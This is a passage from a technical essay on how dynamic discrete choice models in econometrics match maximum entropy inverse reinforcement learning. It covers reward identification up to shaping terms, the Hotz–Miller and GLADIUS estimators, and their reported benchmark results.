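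This is the Gumbel function with location m + σ log ℓ. Cutting the range into smaller pieces no longer raises the overall maximum, because each piece has a lower location. *A Poisson process model for Monte Carlo* (2016) treats the process as a random function that equals minus infinity wherever there is no opportunity.

Adding Q(s,a) to each shock and setting m = −σγ_E gives an expected maximum of

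V(s) = σ log ∫ exp(Q(s,a)/σ) da,

and the density of the chosen action is proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/σ). This is the formula that Haarnoja and colleagues use for robots with continuous actions, so the match between shocks and entropy holds again.

The integral needs a new normalisation, however, because its value depends on the unit in which the analyst measures the action. If the range of servicing amounts has length 1 in thousands of dollars, V is log 1 = 0, but in dollars the length is 1,000 and V is 6.908. The difference is harmless if every state offers the same range and nothing else. But if the owner can also scrap the machine, a single action with an ordinary Gumbel shock and a value of zero, the probability of scrapping is 1/2 when servicing is measured in thousands of dollars and 1/1,001 when it is measured in dollars. The analyst therefore has to decide how many servicing opportunities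 count for as much as one chance to scrap.

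## What has each field gained from the equivalence?

The two fields share an equation, so any result proved about it in one field also holds in the other. Machine learning has adopted methods from econometrics for identifying the reward and estimating it quickly. Econometrics has adopted estimators from machine learning that use neural networks and need no model of the transitions. Most of this exchange happened late, because the match became common knowledge only after several authors had discovered it.

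### Who noticed the match

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey published maximum causal entropy in 2010, more than twenty years after Rust's bus paper. Kang and colleagues call the equivalence a "folk theorem" and credit Stefano Ermon and colleagues with first observing it, in a 2015 paper on pastoralist migration in East Africa.

Sharma, Kitani and Groeger (2017) pointed out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Choice Probabilities* that Rust's equation for V is "exactly the recursive representation" in Ziebart's thesis. Their version of Rust's equation also contains Euler's constant, which doesn't affect choices.

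Four years later, Sanghvi and colleagues, including all three of these authors, compared maximum causal entropy with three econometric estimators. They believed they were the first to connect these methods explicitly. Neither Carnegie Mellon paper cites Ermon's. In 2024, Anselmo Pitombeira-Neto and colleagues derived the equivalence again, starting from random utility. Kang's lecture note and the survey by Rawat and Rust followed in 2026.

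### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

With unlimited data, an analyst would know π(a|s) and p(s'|s,a) exactly. The log ratios of the choice probabilities would still give only the differences between the Q-values in each state, so one number per state, their level, would remain undetermined.

To see what this does to the reward, take any function h of the state and define

r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + β Σ p(s'|s,a) h(s') − h(s).

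If Q and V solve the soft Bellman equation for r, then Q − h and V − h solve it for r'. Putting V − h into the right-hand side gives

r'(s,a) + β Σ p(s'|s,a) [V(s') − h(s')] = Q(s,a) − h(s),

because the two terms in h(s') cancel. Subtracting h(s) from every Q in a state lowers the log-sum-exp by h(s) and leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. So r and r' produce the same behaviour for every h.

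No other rewards lead to the same probabilities. When any two rewards lead to the same probabilities, Q(s,a) − V(s) equals σ log π(a|s) under both, so their Qs differ only by a function of the state, h(s).

Setting h = V gives r'(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s) = σ log π(a|s). This reward, σ times the logarithm of the choice probabilities, reproduces the behaviour exactly, whatever the person's true reward. Under it every state has value zero, so the future doesn't influence choices and the same reward fits with any discount factor β. Choices alone therefore can't identify β, and van der Laan and colleagues treat it as known.

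Only part of this argument depends on the Gumbel distribution. Adding the same number to every Q in a state has no effect on choices, whatever the distribution of the additive shocks, so r' always fits. The formula σ log π(a|s) is specific to Gumbel shocks, though other distributions have their own equivalent.

In machine learning, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell studied the same transformation in 1999 for the hard Bellman equation. They wanted to help agents learn faster by adding hints to the reward, a practice called reward shaping. A badly chosen hint can teach the agent the wrong behaviour, but they proved that hints of the form βh(s') − h(s) never change the optimal policy. For the same reason, an analyst cannot recover the reward from the policy alone. The policy reveals even less about the reward under the hard equation than under the soft one, because an optimal policy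 shows which action is best but not by how much.

### Fixing one reward in each state

Econometricians usually solve the problem by assuming that they know the reward of one action in every state. Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller showed in 1993 that the choice probabilities determine the differences between values, and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar turned this into a formal identification result in 2002. Call the action with the known reward a₀. Since V(s) = Q(s,a₀) − σ log π(a₀|s),

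V(s) = r(s,a₀) − σ log π(a₀|s) + β Σ p(s'|s,a₀) V(s').

Everything here is known except V, which enters linearly, and the equation has one solution because β is below 1. The other rewards then follow from

r(s,a) = V(s) + σ log π(a|s) − β Σ p(s'|s,a) V(s').

For the two-state machine, suppose the analyst knows that a replacement costs 1. Replacing a new machine has a log probability of −1.743 and leads to a new machine, so V(new) = −1 + 1.743 + 0.9 V(new). Solving this gives V(new) = 7.43. The remaining steps recover the rewards for keeping, 1 and 0.

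According to Kang and colleagues, Haoyang Cao and others rediscovered the condition for maximum entropy IRL in 2021. Van der Laan and colleagues generalise it, so that the analyst need only know the average reward in each state under some reference policy. This covers the case where the reward of one action is known in each state, as well as the convention that the rewards in each state add up to zero.

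The assumption is harmless if true, and the data can't show that it is false. Suppose the analyst wrongly assumes that keeping a machine always earns zero. This corresponds to h(new) = 1.818 and h(worn) = 0. All three rewards in the table below produce the same choices.

| State and action | True reward | log π(a\|s) | Reward if keeping earns zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, keep | 1 | −0.192 | 0 |
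| New, replace | −1 | −1.743 | −1.182 |
| Worn, keep | 0 | −0.643 | 0 |
| Worn, replace | −1 | −0.745 | 0.636 |

The reward in the last column makes the owner seem to enjoy replacing a worn machine. It still predicts some changes correctly, as the probability of replacing a worn machine shows.

| Change | Prediction from the true reward | Prediction if keeping earns zero |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.475 | 0.475 |
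| A subsidy of 0.5 for every replacement | 0.561 | 0.561 |
| The estimated payoff of replacing doubles | 0.306 | 0.530 |
| A new machine that is kept wears out with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5 | 0.419 | 0.520 |

The subsidy adds the same amount to both rewards, so they still differ only by a shaping term and imply the same choices. Doubling an estimated payoff also doubles its error, and the analyst predicts more replacements when the true reward implies fewer. The prediction fails for the last change because the shaping term contains the old transition probabilities, so the two rewards no longer imply the same choices once those probabilities change. A change in the discount factor would cause the same problem.

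Some counterfactual predictions remain correct even if a method recovers rewards only up to such a transformation, so Kang and colleagues go too far when they write that counterfactual analysis is then impossible. The subsidy is one example, and van der Laan and colleagues prove that predictions after the removal of an action are another. But the predictions that economists want often involve new transition probabilities, and those need a correctly normalised reward.

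### Values from observed choices

Rust's estimator solves the soft Bellman equation again for every candidate set of reward weights. Hotz and Miller avoid this by estimating the policy π from the data, for example as the share of months in which Zurcher replaced an engine at a given mileage. They then solve a linear system for the value of following π forever, with −σ log π(a|s) as the average shock when action a is chosen. This linear solve is the second half of a Newton round, whose first half computes π from the current values.

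If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the solution is too:

V(s) = Σ θ_k N_k(s) + V_H(s).

Neither the feature totals N_k(s) nor the discounted entropy bonuses V_H(s) depend on the weights, so the analyst calculates them once.

In the machine example, let θ₁ be the reward for keeping a new machine and θ₂ the reward for replacing one. With choice probabilities of 0.825 and 0.525 for keeping, the log odds of replacing are

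worn: 0.83θ₁ + 0.70θ₂ − 0.23,

new: −0.59θ₁ + 0.85θ₂ − 0.11.

The observed log odds are −0.10 and −1.55. Setting the formulas equal to these values gives two linear equations, whose solution is θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = −1 up to rounding. When there are more states than weights, the analyst fits the weights by an ordinary static logit with the totals as explanatory variables.

The Gumbel assumption gives the logit formula and the term −σ log π(a|s). Hotz and Miller's idea also works for other additive shocks, but the formula for the average shock is then different and usually less convenient.

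The method's weakness is that it relies on the observed frequencies in every state the person might reach. If a record contains only two months with a worn machine, the estimated probability of keeping it can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and the error affects the values of all other states. Aguirregabiria and Mira address this by repeating the procedure with the fitted logit probabilities in place of the observed frequencies. Sanghvi and colleagues note that the first round is Hotz and Miller's estimator and that later rounds converge to Rust's, provided the initial frequencies are close enough to the truth.

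### The shortcut in inverse reinforcement learning

Maximum entropy IRL also solves the soft Bellman equation again each time it adjusts the weights. Sharma and colleagues replaced that step with the linear formula. Their algorithm estimates the choice probabilities from the demonstrations and inverts one matrix. At each adjustment, it computes V by multiplication, derives a logit policy, and compares that policy's feature totals with the demonstrator's.

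They tested it against maximum entropy IRL on simulated grids, in which an agent had to reach a target while wind pushed it to a random neighbouring cell with probability 0.3. On a 32 by 32 grid, 50 adjustments took 271 seconds with the new method and 584 with maximum entropy IRL. On a 128 by 128 grid, they took 3,119 and 15,062 seconds. They also tested both methods on Objectworld, a standard test in which the reward is a non-linear function of the distances to coloured objects. With a neural network for the reward, the new method was four to six times as fast.

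The new method needed more demonstrations than maximum entropy IRL, however. In Objectworld, it matched the expert after about 40 trajectories, while maximum entropy IRL needed about 20. On a grid with rewards scattered over blocks of cells, both methods did badly with fewer than 20 trajectories and matched the expert with more than 60, but maximum entropy IRL did better in between.

Sanghvi and colleagues ran a wider comparison in 2021. On a car-driving task with 10,000 states, maximum causal entropy took 4,196 seconds, Aguirregabiria and Mira's repeated method took 589, and Hotz and Miller's took 194. On the largest Objectworld grid, with 4,096 states, the times were 10,699, 341 and 104 seconds. The speedups are larger than in 2017, probably in part because the 2017 algorithm still simulated the policy's path through the grid at every adjustment. The 2021 algorithm calculates how often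 a policy reaches each state only once per round.

In both papers, the baseline solved the soft Bellman equation by repeated substitution. Newton's method would probably have narrowed the gap, as it did in Su and Judd's comparison with Rust's estimator.

Accuracy depended on the features. When three simple features (path, obstacle and goal) described every cell, a few trajectories were enough to estimate the feature totals, and maximum causal entropy did clearly better than the other methods with little data. When each state had its own feature, every method did badly until it had about 400 trajectories. With abundant data, all the methods performed about equally well, so the faster ones were the better choice. The problems were small and simulated, and the timings are now mainly of historical interest, but the trade-off between computation and data follows from the method itself.

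### Estimation without a transition model

All the methods so far need the transition probabilities, which are hard to estimate when the state has many dimensions. Reinforcement learning has long avoided this problem by learning from observed next states, as Q-learning does. In econometrics, Karun Adusumilli and Dita Eckardt adapted two such methods to DDC models in a paper that first circulated in 2019. Kang and colleagues consider one of these methods unstable, and the other is guaranteed to converge only when the values are linear in known variables.

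Kang and colleagues' algorithm, GLADIUS, trains a neural network for Q by minimising two terms together. The first is the negative log-likelihood of the observed choices under the logit formula, which determines the differences between the actions' Q-values in each state. The second penalises violations of the soft Bellman equation for the action with the known reward only, which determines the level of the Q-values.

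The second term is harder to handle because the algorithm uses only one sampled next state at a time. Suppose the analyst knows the reward for keeping a new machine. Next month's value is either 7.433 or 6.435, so even with the correct Q, the target r + βV(s') differs from Q by about 0.45 in one direction or the other. The average squared error is therefore 0.20 instead of zero, and minimising it would favour a wrong Q in which the two next states have similar values.

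GLADIUS trains a second network, ζ(s,a), to predict the average of V(s'). The squared distance between V(s') and this prediction measures how much of the squared temporal-difference error comes from random transitions, so the algorithm multiplies it by β² and subtracts it. After training, the estimated reward is Q(s,a) − βζ(s,a). The temporal-difference term computes V(s') with the log-sum-exp and the likelihood term uses the logit formula, so both depend on the Gumbel assumption.

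The main experiment simulates a version of Rust's problem. Mileage has 20 levels and rises by one to four levels a period. The running cost equals the mileage level, a replacement costs 5 and β = 0.95. Each bus provides 100 periods of data, and the score is the average percentage error of the estimated reward. Rust's estimator had an advantage because it was given the true transition probabilities and the correct linear form of the costs.

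| Buses | GLADIUS | Rust's estimator | SAmQ (merges similar states) | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.44% | 3.62% | 4.92% | 80.55% |
| 1,000 | 0.52% | 0.71% | 1.55% | 72.17% |
| 5,000 | 0.12% | 0.40% | – | 46.45% |

Behavioural cloning fits only the choice probabilities, which don't determine the level of its Q-values, so its errors are large, as the identification argument predicts. Kang and colleagues found that cloning did better than their own method at pure imitation, where the level doesn't matter.

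GLADIUS surprisingly beats an estimator with the correct formula. Kang and colleagues explain that nearly all the data, and so nearly all the score, come from the first five mileage levels. At level 10, which never occurred in one sample of 1,000 buses, GLADIUS estimated a running cost of 9.36 and Rust's estimator 10.12, when the true value was 10. Rust's estimator would be safer for predicting what would happen if engines were kept longer. GLADIUS also takes the true reward of one action in every state as an input, so here it is given one of the two costs.

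The case for GLADIUS is stronger in large problems. Kang and colleagues added irrelevant variables to the state. For 1,000 buses, the error was 1.24% with two such variables, 6.07% with 20 and 11.35% with 100. At 100 variables, a table of transition probabilities would be far too large to store.

They also prove that GLADIUS converges to the best solution, with a statistical error proportional to one over the square root of the sample size. The proof requires the Q network to have at least as many parameters as there are distinct pairs of sampled states and actions. With 100 extra variables, almost all of the roughly 80,000 training observations are distinct states, and a network with two layers of ten units has far fewer parameters than that. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the most impressive result.

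### Confidence intervals for flexible models

Economists also need to know how uncertain an estimate is. Classical DDC methods provide standard errors if the reward has a known form with a few parameters. Flexible machine-learning estimates have small but systematic errors, which can shift a final answer by more than its apparent margin of error.

Van der Laan and colleagues avoid estimating the true reward where they can, and use log π(a|s) instead. With σ = 1, it differs from the true reward only by a shaping term. Along any path, the discounted shaping terms telescope to −h(s₀), so using log π changes the value of every policy by the same amount. For the owner of a new machine, the rule of always replacing when worn is worth 3.793 under the true reward and −3.640 under log π, while the owner's own choices are worth 1.853 and −5.580. The difference between the two policies is 1.940 under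 either reward, so an analyst can compute it without knowing the true reward. This step needs the Gumbel assumption, because with other shocks log π would not be a valid reward.

They then add two corrections to the estimated value of a policy. One averages the violations of the Bellman equation in the data, giving more weight to states and actions that the policy would reach more often than the person did. The other corrects for errors in the estimated log π, and would be unnecessary if the analyst could observe the rewards. After both corrections, the remaining error depends on products of the estimation errors, so it vanishes quickly even if each of them shrinks slowly.

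In simulations with two continuous state variables, four actions and 10,000 trajectories, the corrections reduced the average error for a fixed policy from 0.082 to 0.014, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in 97.0% of 300 runs. For a person who chooses again from a restricted list of actions, the error fell from 0.064 to 0.009 and the intervals contained the true value in 94.3% of runs. With 2,500 trajectories, coverage in the restricted case was 90.0%, so the intervals are somewhat too narrow in smaller samples.

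Van der Laan and colleagues also reanalysed two classic economic problems. One is Donna Gilleskie's 1998 study of how sick employees decide each day whether to work and whether to see a doctor, which they reconstructed from 731 illness episodes. With β = 0.95, banning visits in the first three days of an illness would reduce the discounted number of visits by 0.225 (interval 0.197 to 0.253). The other is Hotz and Miller's 1993 study of the contraceptive choices of 2,104 couples. Removing the option of sterilisation would change the discounted number of births by −0.004 (interval −0.019 to 0.011), because most couples would switch to temporary methods.

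In both studies, the estimated value rises by about 0.38 at β = 0.95 when people lose an option. For someone who receives the Gumbel shocks as real payoffs, value would have to fall, because a log-sum-exp over fewer actions is always smaller. The estimate rises because it leaves out the shocks, so it doesn't show that patients would welcome the ban.
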